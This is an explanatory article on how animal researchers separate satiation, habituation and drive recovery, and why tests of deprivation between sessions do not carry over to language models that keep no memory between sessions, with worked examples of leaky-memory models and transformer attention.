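# Testing satiation, habituation and drive recovery in language models without memory between sessions

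## What are satiation, habituation and recovery, and what does a language model keep between sessions?

Satiation, habituation and drive recovery are patterns of change in behaviour over time that animal researchers use to work out what an animal wants. The researchers withhold something, supply it freely, wait, and record how hard the animal works for it at each stage. Some researchers have begun to ask related questions about large language models. The main obstacle is memory, because many of the animal tests run over several days and rely on the animal's body to carry something from one day to the next, while most language models keep nothing between sessions.

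### A rat, a lever and a full stomach

In the textbook case, a rat presses a lever for food while it is hungry, stops once it has eaten enough, and presses again the next day.

Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, ran a version of this as a preliminary check for a study of brain chemistry. They kept eight rats at 85 per cent of their free-feeding weight and trained them to press for food pellets. On a test day each rat first worked through up to 15 trials hungry. In each trial a lever slid out, and the first press after five seconds earned a pellet. The rat then spent 30 minutes in the same box with 20 grams of pellets, 20 grams of its ordinary chow, or no food at all, and afterwards worked through up to 15 more trials. Pressing fell after the pellets and after the chow. It did not fall after the empty half hour, so time in the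 box and the work already done were not enough to slow the rats down. (The sample is small, and the chow result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, with p = 0.047 against 0.008 for the pellets.)

A drive is an internal state that makes an animal or system seek something. It grows while that thing is denied and falls when the animal or system obtains it. In this experiment, the drive is hunger. Deprivation means withholding something for a set time to see whether the effort to get it rises. Satiation is a fall in seeking something because the animal or system has obtained enough of it. Drive recovery is the return of seeking after satiation, once time has passed without the thing sought. Robke and colleagues ran the three feeding conditions on separate days and opened each day with a hungry test. They therefore assumed drive recovery would occur, since a rat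 that had eaten its fill in one test had to be hungry again by the next.

According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, psychologists from about 1900 to the 1970s typically thought of a drive as an unpleasant state that pushes an animal to act until food or water removes it. Some findings fit this view poorly. Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and soon became obese. In some studies, rats that could press a bar to send nutrients straight to their stomachs did not press it, and in studies where they did, they got only about 30 per cent of their normal intake this way. The article argues that hunger mostly raises the value of food and of the cues that signal it.

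Drive can still be defined more weakly, as a state that grows when something is denied and falls when it is obtained, whether or not the state is unpleasant. But the dogs complicate the word "obtained", because they still sought food when their bodies had the calories. An experimenter therefore has to supply what the animal seeks, which may differ from what it needs.

### Habituation, and two meanings of "recovery"

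Behaviour can also weaken when no need is involved. An animal startles at a sudden harmless noise, startles less at the fifth repetition, and hardly reacts by the thirtieth. Fruit flies, for example, jump when the light briefly goes dark, but jump less and less often as this is repeated (Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann, 2026, *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*).

In habituation, a response weakens when a stimulus is repeated and recovers when the stimulus is withheld. The standard definition, which Rankin, Abrams and colleagues (2008) set out in *Habituation Revisited* with a list of ten characteristics, excludes weakening caused by tired senses or muscles. Smart and colleagues treat only two of the ten as necessary, the weakening and the recovery after a rest.

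The word "recovery" has two senses. In drive recovery, a want comes back, as when the rat goes looking for food again. In spontaneous recovery, a weakened response comes back only because the stimulus has been withheld for a time, as when the fly jumps at the next flash after a break. The fly never wanted the flash, so going without it was not a deprivation. The two can still look the same on a chart, with a high start, a decline, a gap and another high start.

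Satiation and habituation are hardest to tell apart when the response earns a reward. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, let rats poke their snouts into a hole to switch on a light for five seconds. The rats poked most in the first six minutes of each half-hour session and then slowed. A light does not fill a rat's stomach, so bodily satiation does not explain the decline. The rats poked more at the start of the next session than at the end of the last one, and earlier similar studies had found that responding recovered more after longer gaps.

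Lloyd and colleagues argue that habituation is also at work when the reward is food. Researchers had commonly attributed the decline within a session to satiation until Frances McSweeney and her students produced evidence for habituation. Loose terminology added to the confusion. An early theorist called the waning appeal of a repeated sight "stimulus satiation". Some later researchers found that praise had less effect on people who had already received plenty of it and described their need for approval as sated, although repetition alone could have produced the same result. Lloyd and colleagues are arguing for habituation, but they concede that satiation is difficult to dismiss completely for food and water.

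Robke's rats show why satiation and habituation are hard to tell apart. The rats that filled up on pellets had also tasted many of them, so either process could have slowed them. Rats that ate chow, a different food, also slowed, which suggests satiation.

### What a language model is at the moment of use

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text, often a word or part of one. It takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating these steps to build an answer.

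Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern this calculation, and ordinary use does not change them. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, identifies a basic error in popular accounts, the belief that a model keeps learning while people talk to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the point as a formula, f(p) → a, where the model f turns a prompt p into an answer a. The prompt determines the answer but does not alter f, so the next call starts from the same function.

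Everything specific to the present conversation therefore has to be in the prompt. The context window is the text a language model can take into account when it produces its next token. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and says it includes the instructions, all earlier messages, any documents and the answer in progress. The context windows of Anthropic's current Claude models hold up to a million tokens, or roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*, by the estimate in Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

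A chat feels continuous because the application sends the model the whole conversation again at every turn. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request for text as "independent and stateless" and illustrates this with a knock-knock joke, in which the developer includes the earlier lines in the request for the next one.

An animal's session is one test period, while a model's is one run that begins with a fresh context. A model's session may contain hundreds of requests, which are connected only because each one includes the text of those before it. A new session does not include that text.

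### Where a past event could leave a trace

Lin separates three kinds of memory in systems built on language models. They correspond to the places where an earlier event might leave a trace: the weights, the current context, and a store outside the model.

Conversations do not directly change a model's weights. A company may keep logs and use them in later training, but any trace then appears in the retrained model, not in the one that had the conversation. (OpenAI states that it does not train on data sent through its programming interface without explicit consent.) A few research designs do update a model's weights while it is in use. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes such approaches, including Titans and test-time training. An experimenter with access to such a system could run tests that others cannot.

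The current context holds a full record of the session for as long as the text stays in the window. While it runs, a model also caches intermediate results from processing that text to avoid repeating the work. *Learning to Remember* (2026) classes these caches as short-term or session-level memory, which need not persist from one independent interaction to the next. The record can lose detail even within a session, because many applications replace a conversation with a summary when it nears the limit of the window (compaction). For example, the summary might record two hundred presentations of the same stimulus only as "many".

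An external store is a file or database that the surrounding software reads and writes. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes a note. When the user opens a new conversation on Thursday, the software inserts the note into the context before the user's first message. The model's weights are the same on both days, and the store affects the model by changing the text in its context.

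Persistent memory is anything a system stores in one session that can change its behaviour in a later one. Examples include a note saved from an earlier session, a saved conversation that a developer later reopens, and a change to the weights. Software often inserts such notes without showing them to the user, so an experimenter using a consumer app may wrongly believe that a session is fresh.

### The second day

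Suppose two rats have been on short rations. On Monday evening, one eats until it is full and the other gets nothing. On Tuesday morning, an experimenter puts each in front of a lever. How hard each rat presses depends on how much it ate on Monday, how long ago that was, and anything it learned about the lever on Monday.

Suppose a language model writes fifty poems in one long session on Monday. On Tuesday, the experimenter opens a new session and offers the model a choice between writing a poem and checking some arithmetic. In a comparison condition, the experimenter runs only the Tuesday session. If the model chooses the poem with probability 0.7 in the comparison condition, it also does so with probability 0.7 after the fifty poems. This is because the output y of the Tuesday session follows the distribution P(y | c₂, W), where c₂ is the text of that session and W is the model's weights.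 The text of the Monday session, c₁, could make a difference only if it had changed W or if something had copied part of it into c₂.

The distribution of outputs is identical in both conditions, but the words will vary because software usually draws each token partly at random. Lin warns against confusing what a model has learned with any one sample from it. With ten Tuesday runs per condition, chance alone might produce seven poems in one condition and five in the other. A researcher who ran each condition only once could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of Monday.

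Animal tests that use deprivation between sessions can't be applied to a model without persistent memory, because nothing builds up while no session is running. The model's responses follow the same distribution after an hour as after a year, provided that the prompt does not mention the date and the company has not replaced the model.

The effect of starting a new session also looks like recovery. If a response weakens over forty repetitions in one session, it will be back at full strength at the start of the next, much as the rats' snout-poking was in the experiments with the light. The rats' response returned depending on how long they had been away from the light, but the model's returns fully after any gap, because the new session doesn't contain the forty repetitions. This reset is not evidence of spontaneous recovery or drive recovery.

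### Three claims to keep apart

Researchers can show that a response weakens with repetition by counting lever presses, startle jumps or the words in a model's replies. A falling count could result from fatigue, satiation or habituation. In a language model, it could also result from changes to the text in the context window.

To call the weakening habituation, a researcher has to rule out tired senses and muscles as the cause and show that the response returns when the stimulus is withheld. Even then, the finding implies very little about wanting. Smart and colleagues' examples of habituation include a single-celled pond organism that contracts when jolted. They also include an electronic circuit that nobody thinks wants anything, but its output voltage shrinks under repeated pulses and recovers after a pause.

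The claim that a drive lies behind the behaviour is stronger and needs more evidence than a stable preference. Effort should rise with deprivation, fall once the thing has been obtained, and rise again later. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, they asked the models to choose between pairs of tasks. The models tended to choose the task they had rated higher, and where a model made the same choice twice, the chosen task had scored 12 points more on average. Nahum and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had motivation.

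The results are good evidence of a consistent ranking, but a ranking built into fixed weights would produce the same numbers. The experiment did not withhold a favourite task, provide plenty of it, or wait to see whether the preference came back. Similarly, if a rat preferred pellets to chow equally strongly whether it was starving or full, that preference would not be evidence of hunger.

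## How do animal experiments tell a drive from habituation or fatigue?

Animal researchers can test for a drive by withholding something, supplying it freely or replacing it with something similar. Used alone, each method leaves other explanations open, because an animal may slow down or start again for reasons unrelated to a drive.

### Withholding something and measuring effort

In 1957, the psychologist Robert Butler tested whether monkeys would work harder for something to look at after going without it. He kept them in a plain enclosure for up to eight hours, then counted how often they opened a window onto the room outside. They opened it more often after longer confinement, but the increase levelled off after about four hours. Confinement might also make a monkey more active in general, so this kind of test is stronger when the animal has something unrelated to do as well.

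To dust-bathe, a hen squats in loose litter, shakes it through its feathers and rubs against the ground. Olsson and Keeling (2005) report in *Why in earth?* that a bath lasts about 20 minutes and that hens with unlimited litter take one roughly every two days.

Nørgaard-Nielsen and Vestergaard (1981), in *Dustbathing Behaviour of Uropygial Gland Extirpated Domestic Hens*, covered the litter in two pens for either 27 or 75 hours. They then uncovered it and timed how long each hen took to start bathing and how long the bath lasted. They repeated each period 15 times in random order, with at least two days of free access in between. The eight hens started sooner and bathed longer after 75 hours than after 27. Every deprivation period ended at 1 p.m., close to the time of day when hens bathe most, so daily rhythm does not explain the difference. An earlier experiment by Vestergaard found a gradual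 increase over deprivation periods from 5 to 105 hours.

The two researchers also tested a theory about what was building up, which held that oil from a gland near the tail collects in the feathers until it triggers a bath. They removed the gland from half of the hens. If the theory were right, these hens would have bathed less and shown no effect of deprivation, but they bathed sooner and longer than the others, and deprivation affected them too. This result counts against the theory but is not conclusive, because the feathers of both groups contained about the same amount of oil. Olsson and Keeling describe clearer evidence, in which chicks of a featherless strain also bathed more after deprivation. An experimenter can therefore measure a tendency that grows with deprivation without knowing what in the body produces it.

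### Preventing a behaviour and looking for a rebound

Rebound occurs when an animal that has been prevented from doing something does it more than usual once it can again. Nicol (1987), in *Behavioural responses of laying hens following a period of spatial restriction*, housed six hens singly in cages of 847 square centimetres, about 29 centimetres on a side, and six in cages nearly three times as large. After four weeks, Nicol moved the birds to large test cages and watched them in matched pairs. The hens from the small cages immediately began to stretch their wings and legs, flap, raise their feathers and wag their tails at a high rate, which they had rarely done in the small cages.

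Nicol suggests that the hens' motivation to stretch and flap may have grown during the four weeks, or that they may have been reacting to the novelty of a larger cage. In a repeat of the experiment, hens that had spent a second four weeks in small cages rebounded even more strongly. These hens had seen a test cage before, which is weak evidence against the novelty explanation, although the cage may have seemed new again after a month away.

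Researchers also disagree about what a rebound implies for an animal's welfare. *Why in earth?* calls the evidence on hens' motivation to dust-bathe "somewhat conflicting". *Animal Welfare and Food Safety Aspects of Confining Broiler Chickens to Cages* cites Widowski and Duncan's suggestion that dust-bathing is a pleasure rather than a need. Both views are compatible with a drive in the weaker sense, which need not be unpleasant.

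### Prefeeding and outcome devaluation

In prefeeding, the experimenter lets an animal have as much of the reward as it wants before the test, as Robke and colleagues did with their rats. Outcome devaluation is a more precise version, in which the experimenter lowers the value of one reward and checks whether the animal works less for that reward in particular.

Panayi and Killcross (2022), in *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, trained rats to press one lever for a lemon-flavoured sugar solution and another for a peppermint-flavoured solution of maltodextrin, a starch product. They then let each rat drink freely from one of the liquids for an hour and moved it straight to the test chamber, where pressing earned nothing. Because the test gives no rewards, the rat cannot be reacting to fresh sips. If it presses the lemon lever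 less after an hour of drinking lemon, it must be combining what it learned about the lever with the liquid's current value.

Even this design does not fully separate satiation from habituation, because a rat that drinks lemon solution for an hour also tastes lemon for an hour. Panayi and Killcross found evidence that the tasting matters. They taught rats that certain sounds signalled each liquid. Such a sound normally makes a rat press the lever for that liquid more, but it no longer did so after the rat had drunk the liquid for an hour. Other researchers had found that the effect persisted when the liquid was devalued by pairing it with illness, and when rats became less hungry in general, so Panayi and Killcross attribute its loss to habituation to the liquid's sensory properties. Two other groups had reported that the effect persists after free access to the liquid, but both tested rats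 with two levers at once, so a change in pressing on one lever could have affected pressing on the other. Panayi and Killcross got their result both with two levers and with one.

### Sensory-specific satiety

Many people who want no more of the main course still want dessert. In sensory-specific satiety, the desire for a food falls as someone eats it, while the desire for foods with a different taste or texture stays the same. *Correlates of neural adaptation to food cues and taste* describes habituation as a leading explanation for this.

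In *Within- and between-session variety effects in a food-seeking habituation paradigm*, Bouton, Todd and colleagues looked for the same pattern in how hard rats work for food. They kept 32 rats at 80 per cent of their starting weight and gave them a 30-minute session each day, in which every fourth lever press earned a small pellet. In the sessions compared, some rats earned only grain pellets, some only sugar pellets, and some an unpredictable mixture. All the rats started fast and slowed down, but those on the mixture slowed more gradually and pressed more overall. The two kinds of pellet supply almost the same energy, so the rats on the mixture took in more calories than the others. A full stomach therefore does not readily explain why their pressing declined more gradually.

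On day 18, the researchers switched the pellets after ten minutes. Rats that went from grain to sugar pressed more, as expected if they had habituated to grain. Rats that went from sugar to grain pressed less at first and exceeded their usual rate only in the last three minutes. Bouton and colleagues attribute the early drop to contrast, meaning that an acceptable food is less attractive just after a better one. To control for contrast, they compared rats that were working for the same pellet but had eaten different pellets in the first ten minutes. Rats working for grain pressed more if they had just had sugar than if they had been eating grain all along, and rats working for sugar pressed more if they had just had grain. The rats that went from the mixture to sugar alone slowed down, although rats generally worked harder for sugar than for grain.

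### The ten hallmarks of habituation

Thompson and Spencer published a list of nine characteristics of habituation in 1966. Rankin and colleagues met in August 2007 to revise it. They substantially changed only a few items and added a tenth, on long-term habituation.

1. The response weakens as the stimulus is repeated, until it levels off. Thompson and Spencer's version, as summarised in Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation*, adds that the fall is usually a negative exponential, so it is steep at first and then flattens. A person in a new flat may wake at every passing train on the first night and at only a few by the end of the week.
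2. The response shows at least partial spontaneous recovery if the stimulus stops for a time. The pupae of mealworm beetles contract their abdomens less and less under a steady light, but Bernal-Gamboa, García-Salazar and Gámez (2021), in *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)*, found that they contracted more again after an hour in the dark.
3. Over several cycles of repetition and rest, the weakening becomes faster or deeper. Lloyd and colleagues found that their rats' poking for light dropped more sharply after the first six minutes as the sessions went on.
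4. More frequent stimulation weakens the response faster or further, and recovery is faster too. A door that slams every ten seconds stops making people jump sooner than one that slams every ten minutes.
5. The response to a weak stimulus fades faster than the response to a strong one, and a very strong stimulus may produce no fading at all. In an earlier study that Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues describe, pupae habituated more slowly to an electric current of 50 microamps than to one of 4.
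6. The effects of repetition can keep accumulating after the response has levelled off. If an animal stops reacting after 20 repetitions and the experimenter continues to 200, the response may take longer to return.
7. The weakening is at least partly specific to the repeated stimulus. Pupae that had habituated to a steady light contracted more when the light began to flash.
8. A different stimulus can restore the response to the original one, which is dishabituation. Stahlman (2011) reports that crabs which had stopped withdrawing from a visual predator did so again after a 50-second noise at 95 decibels. A 10-second noise at 89 decibels had no significant effect.
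9. Dishabituation itself weakens with repetition. If the experimenter kept sounding the loud noise, it should restore less of the crabs' withdrawal each time.
10. Some schedules of repetition have effects that last for hours, days or weeks. In one of the experiments that van der Miesen, Joosten and colleagues (2023), in *Habituation to pain*, review, 28 people received painful heat on the forearm on eight days and rated it as less intense and less unpleasant as the days went by.

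The list describes behaviour without explaining what happens inside the animal. It covers responses that a stimulus triggers, such as a startle or a contraction. Researchers have argued for decades over whether it also applies to things an animal does to earn a reward.

### Why does an animal slow down while working for food?

*Operant conditioning*, a page from McSweeney's laboratory at Washington State University, reports that animals working for a reward usually start a session slowly, speed up to a peak and then slow down. McSweeney attributes this pattern mainly to changes in the reward's value. The animal first becomes more responsive to the reward's sensory properties (sensitization), then less responsive (habituation). On this view, habituation may also explain why animals stop running, which researchers usually attribute to fatigue, and why people stop playing video games, which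 they usually attribute to boredom.

The dispute is partly about words. McSweeney (2004), in *Dynamic changes in reinforcer effectiveness*, objects that early researchers used the label "satiation" without doing the experiments to justify it. Murphy, McSweeney and colleagues (2003), in *Dynamic changes in reinforcer effectiveness*, point out that satiation with food differs from satiation with water. The behavior of a full rat therefore does not show how a child will behave after a lot of praise. The dispute is also about facts. If a rat stopped pressing because its stomach was full, a sudden noise should not make it start again.

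Two pigeon studies support satiation as an explanation for declines in responding within a session. Bizo, Bogdanov and Killeen (1998), in *Satiation causes within-session decreases in instrumental responding*, found that pigeons' response rates fell more steeply when they received more food. The steepest declines were in the birds that ate least when food was freely available. Both findings fit satiation, since a bird fills up sooner if it gets more food or has a smaller capacity. DeMarse, Killeen and Baker (1999), in *Satiation, capacity, and within-session responding*, measured how much grain each pigeon could eat in an hour. Three ways of measuring this gave fairly stable results, and the researchers used one of them to group the birds before testing how they pecked for food. This measure of capacity therefore did not depend on the pecking they wanted to explain.

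McSweeney and Murphy (2000), in *Criticisms of the satiety hypothesis as an explanation for within-session decreases*, replied to four papers in favour of satiation, arguing that the papers had not adequately addressed evidence that fits habituation and is hard to reconcile with satiation. Habituation could also explain the link with appetite, because a pigeon that habituates quickly to the taste of grain would eat less free grain and also slow down sooner when working for it.

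Satiation and habituation probably both contribute when the reward is food. The chow result from Robke's rats points to satiation, but Bouton's rats kept pressing longer for a mixture of pellets even though they ate more, which suggests habituation. How much each process contributes presumably depends on how hungry the animal is, how large the rewards are and how long the session lasts.

### A reward that cannot fill a stomach

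Lloyd and colleagues rewarded rats with light, which does not fill the stomach. Their first attempts, which failed and were not published, instead kept the rats in a lit box and rewarded each poke with five seconds of darkness. The rats had hour-long sessions every day and poked less over the days. The researchers later concluded that such long sessions might have caused so much habituation that the rats did not recover by the next day, as the sixth hallmark would suggest.

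In a later experiment, rats first spent ten sessions in the box without any reward, so that the box was no longer new. They then had ten half-hour sessions in which poking could switch on a light. Every poke worked for some rats, while for others a poke worked only about once every six minutes on average, which allows around five lights per session. The rats that could get fewer lights poked more, and their poking fell less steeply within the session.

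This is the opposite of what usually happens with food, where hungry animals respond more when rewards are more frequent. It fits the fourth hallmark, and it counts against fatigue because the rats that poked more should have tired sooner. But slower habituation may not explain the result. A rat rewarded only occasionally cannot tell which poke will work, and animals often persist under such conditions for other reasons.

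Rats that poke more have further to fall, so Lloyd and colleagues worked out a measure of habituation that does not depend on the total number of pokes. They divide the session into equal periods and calculate

HR = 100 × (F − M) / (N × T),

where F is the number of responses in the first period, M the number in the lowest period, N the total for the session, and T the time in minutes between the midpoints of the first and lowest periods. Suppose a rat pokes 40, 20, 15, 15 and 10 times in five periods of six minutes. F is 40, M is 10, N is 100 and T is 24, so HR is 1.25. On average, the rat's responding per period fell by 1.25 per cent of the session total every minute. A rat with twice as many pokes in every period would get the same score.

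Lloyd and colleagues also tested the seventh and eighth hallmarks in hour-long sessions. In one test, poking switched on a light at the front of the box for the first 30 minutes and a light at the back for the next 30. The rats had slowed down by the halfway point, and the change of light raised their poking above its normal level for that part of the session. Muscle fatigue could not have caused the slowdown, because the rats made the same movement for both lights. In the other test, the light stayed in one place and a loud warbling tone sounded for six minutes in the middle of the session. Poking rose during the tone, but this is weaker evidence than the result with the light, since a loud noise may simply make rats more active. A stricter test of dishabituation would measure poking for the light after the tone had stopped.

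They count six of the ten hallmarks as good descriptions of how rats respond when light is the reward. They also describe an experiment in which people clicked on a square to earn food, pictures or statements such as "good job". Once a participant's clicking had fallen below a third of its initial rate, the experimenters changed something, such as the type or amount of reward, the schedule or the colour of the screen. Clicking rose in 89 per cent of the people who experienced a change. That figure combines changes to the reward with changes to the surroundings, so it shows that the decline was reversible but not which kind of change reversed it.

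### Tests that separate the explanations

The table shows what to expect when an animal has slowed down for only one reason. "Satiation" here means the animal has met a bodily need, such as hunger.

| What the experimenter does | If satiation is the cause | If habituation is the cause | If fatigue is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the reward | Little or no recovery, if the new reward meets the same need | Recovery | No recovery, if the movement is the same |
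| Presents an unrelated stimulus | No recovery | Recovery, if the stimulus is strong enough | No recovery |
| Delivers rewards more often | Steeper fall | Steeper fall | No change, if the number of responses is the same |
| Makes each reward larger | Steeper fall | Shallower fall | No change, if the number of responses is the same |
| Waits, then tests again | Recovery as the body uses up what it took in | Recovery, at least in part | Recovery after rest |

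Changing the reward is a good test only if the new reward is not simply better. Bouton and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which rats slowed less when food pellets sometimes replaced a grape-flavoured liquid, but the rats may just have liked pellets more. Switching in both directions, or comparing animals working for the same reward after different histories, controls for such a preference. A satiated animal may also respond to a change of reward. A thirsty rat that has drunk its fill may still work for food, because food meets a different need.

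The main risk of using an unrelated stimulus is missing habituation that is present. Stahlman's weaker noise did not restore the crabs' withdrawal, and anyone who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that dishabituation does not occur in crabs. Stahlman suggests that a noise can both distract and sensitize an animal, and that these effects interact. Another risk is that the interruption gives the animal a rest. Bouton and colleagues cite a study in which removing the lever for three minutes made rats press more afterwards. They treat this as a sign of habituation, but a three-minute rest would also reduce fatigue.

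Varying the rate of reward is the least useful way to distinguish satiation from habituation. In *Behavioral economics and within-session changes in responding*, McSweeney and Swindell (1999) had pigeons and rats make between 5 and 120 responses per reward and found that responding usually changed more within a session when rewards came faster. Either process could explain this, because an animal that gets more food per minute both fills up faster and tastes the food more often. Varying the size of each reward is more informative, because the fifth hallmark implies that larger rewards should slow habituation, whereas they should speed up satiation.

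Waiting does little to distinguish satiation, habituation and fatigue, because animals recover from all three. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues therefore needed several groups of pupae. After 13 minutes of steady light, one group spent an hour in darkness before the light came on again. It then contracted more, but rest could explain that. Other groups went directly to flashing light or vibration and also contracted more, which exhausted muscles would not have allowed. A group that stayed under the steady light showed no change. The speed of recovery can still help when researchers know how long each process takes. A rat's muscles may recover within minutes, while a large meal keeps it full for much longer.

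### What deprivation adds

An animal may respond less because it has met a need, because it is tired, or because it has habituated, so a fall in responding does not by itself establish a drive. Calling the fall satiation assumes that there was a drive to satisfy. Ruling out fatigue still leaves habituation. If a change of reward or a sudden noise then restores the response, habituation becomes more likely and satiation less likely.

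A graded effect of deprivation is better evidence because it connects an animal's effort to how long it has been deprived. If hens kept from dust for 75 hours bathe sooner and for longer than hens kept from it for 27 hours, something in the birds has changed with time. A fixed preference for dust would produce the same behavior in both groups.

But spontaneous recovery also increases with time. Rats that have habituated to a light recover more after a longer break, so testing them after one day and after three could produce a rising curve without any drive. Behaviour that exceeds its usual level is not enough to show a drive either, because the usual level may already reflect habituation. A hen that lives on litter may have stopped reacting to it, and taking the litter away for three days could make it interesting again.

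Some findings on hens are hard to explain as recovery from habituation to dust. Olsson and Keeling report that hens without litter go through the movements of a dust bath on the bare floor, so the behaviour does not depend on a fresh encounter with dust. Hens that always have litter stop bathing and start again about two days later. The most direct evidence comes from chicks of the junglefowl, the wild form of the domestic hen. As early as the eighth day of life, chicks that had waited longer for their first access to dust bathed more when they got it. They could not have been recovering from habituation to dust, because they had never had access to it. Age is still a possible confound, since chicks bathe much more in their second week than in their first, so the comparison has to be between chicks of the same age.

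## What internal state do habituation and recovery require, and does a context window supply it?

If the junglefowl chicks bathed more because they had waited longer, something in their bodies changed during the wait. Habituation also requires an internal change. An animal that hardly reacts to the thirtieth noise must keep some trace of the first twenty-nine, and if it jumps again the next morning, that trace must have faded overnight. Smart and colleagues worked out how simple a system that habituates and recovers can be, which lets us check whether a language model has the necessary parts.

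They first turn the two necessary hallmarks, weakening and spontaneous recovery, into inequalities. Let y[k] be the largest response after the kth presentation. Weakening requires that y[k+1] never exceed y[k], and that it be strictly smaller over at least the first few presentations. Recovery requires some number m such that, after m skipped presentations, the next response is larger than y[k], the last one before the gap. The response need not return to full strength, and the gap can be any length. These conditions don't refer to nerves or muscles, so y[k] could equally be the number of words in a model's kth reply or the probability of a particular answer.

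### Why a linear system cannot habituate

A system is linear if its response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each alone. It is time-invariant if delaying the input delays the response by the same amount and changes nothing else. Smart and colleagues show that a system with both properties cannot habituate if its output can't be negative, such as a count of jumps or a rate of nerve firing.

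Let h(t) be a linear system's response to a single pulse at time 0. A second pulse at time T, given alone, would produce the same response later, h(t − T). By linearity, the response to both pulses is h(t) + h(t − T). After the second pulse, the output is therefore a full copy of the first response plus whatever remains of the original. That remainder cannot be negative, so the second response is at least as large as the first.

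The argument fails if the output can change sign, because a linear system's responses can then shrink with repetition. One example is a weight on a heavily damped spring, with velocity as the response. After one push, the spring slowly pulls the weight back, so the velocity remaining from that push is negative and a second push produces a lower peak velocity.

A language model meets the requirement for a nonlinear step, but the memory requirement is harder to meet. Its outputs are probabilities, which are never negative, but the calculation that produces them is nonlinear at many points.

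### A leaky memory

Smart and colleagues build their minimal system from two equations:

dx/dt = βu − αx

y = u σ(x), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + x^N)

Here u is the strength of the stimulus at a given moment, which is zero when the stimulus is absent. x is a memory of recent stimulation, and dx/dt is its rate of change. The constant β sets how much the stimulus adds to the memory, and α sets how fast the memory decays. The response is y. The function σ(x) is the share of the stimulus that gets through. It is 1 when the memory is empty and falls towards 0 as the memory fills. The exponent N, which is at least 1, sets how steeply it falls.

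The leak is needed because the response can recover only if σ depends on how much stimulation there has been recently. If σ declined only with the time since the start of the experiment, the responses would shrink, but they would keep shrinking through a rest.

In an example with N = 1 and time divided into equal slots, a brief pulse of strength 1 adds 1 to the memory, and half of the memory leaks away before the next slot. If the memory is x just before a pulse, it is (x + 1)/2 one slot later. If the memory starts empty and a pulse arrives in every slot, x is 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 for the first four pulses, and the responses are 1, 0.67, 0.57 and 0.53.

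After the pulses stop, each silent slot halves the memory. The table shows the response to a single test pulse after gaps of different lengths. The last column shows the response if the memory changes only when a pulse arrives.

| Silent slots before the test pulse | Memory x | Response with a leak | Response if silence causes no decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
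| 2 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Without decay, the response would still be 0.52 after a million silent slots. But both versions give the same first four responses, so a researcher who recorded only the decline could not tell them apart.

The leaky version also produces part of the fourth hallmark, the effect of frequency. With a pulse in every second slot, three quarters of the memory leaks away between pulses, so the responses fall less, from 1 to 0.80, 0.76 and then 0.75. It does not produce the other part, faster recovery after more frequent stimulation, because α alone sets the speed of recovery. Smart and colleagues produce this by connecting two memories in series, one fast and one slow. Rapid pulses keep the fast memory full, so little reaches the slow one, and less has to decay before the response recovers. Dishabituation needs a further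 term that drains the memory when a different stimulus arrives.

A system this simple can describe the behavior of real animals. Boon and colleagues, whose work Smart and colleagues review, fitted a three-parameter version to the jumps of more than a hundred flies, using 1,050 responses from each. Smart and colleagues warn that a good fit does not show that any particular molecule corresponds to x. Similarly, a good fit to a language model's replies would not show that any particular part of the model corresponds to x.

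### Recovery that needs a push

An electronic material can lose its response under repetition without regaining it by itself. Smart and colleagues describe experiments on nickel oxide, whose electrical resistance changes when it meets hydrogen. Its response shrank under repeated pulses of hydrogen. Stopping the hydrogen did not bring the response back on the timescale of the experiment, but a pulse of ozone did. In another experiment, researchers drove the same material with electrical pulses, and its resistance drifted back to baseline once the pulses stopped.

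The ozone result shows elicited recovery, in which a new input restores the response, while the electrical result shows spontaneous recovery. Because both occur in the same material, a researcher cannot infer the type of recovery from what a system is made of, and has to test what happens when the stimulus stops and nothing replaces it.

### What a transformer holds during a session

Most large language models are transformers, a type of network that processes each token using the tokens before it and then produces the next one.

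1. It converts each token in the context into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and takes account of the token's position.
2. In each of many layers, it calculates three further vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what information would be useful at this point, the key describes what a token has to offer, and the value is the information itself.
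3. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, which gives each a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. It averages the values using these weights, adds the result to the current token's vector, processes the vector further and passes it to the next layer.
5. After the last layer, it converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

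In symbols, if q is the current query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the length of the key, then the weight on token i is

wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d),

and the information retrieved is Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ.

Later tokens do not change the keys and values of earlier ones, so software can cache them without affecting the result. The cache is a list that grows with every token, whereas x in the leaky memory is a single number that each pulse overwrites. After forty presentations of a stimulus, the cache contains separate entries for all forty. A later token can use those entries to estimate the number of presentations, but the model keeps no running total outside the entries.

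A silent wait does not change the model's next-token probabilities. For a text c and weights W, the keys and values are a fixed function of c and W, and so are the probabilities. Elapsed time is not an input. If an experimenter presents a stimulus forty times and presents it again the next morning in the same session, the model calculates its reply from the same text with the same weights, so the probabilities are the same as if the experimenter had carried on at once. If the software deleted the cache overnight, it recomputes the same keys and values from the text, apart from tiny rounding differences.

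As with separate sessions, this holds only if the company has not replaced the model, the sampling settings stay the same, and the context does not mention the new date or time.

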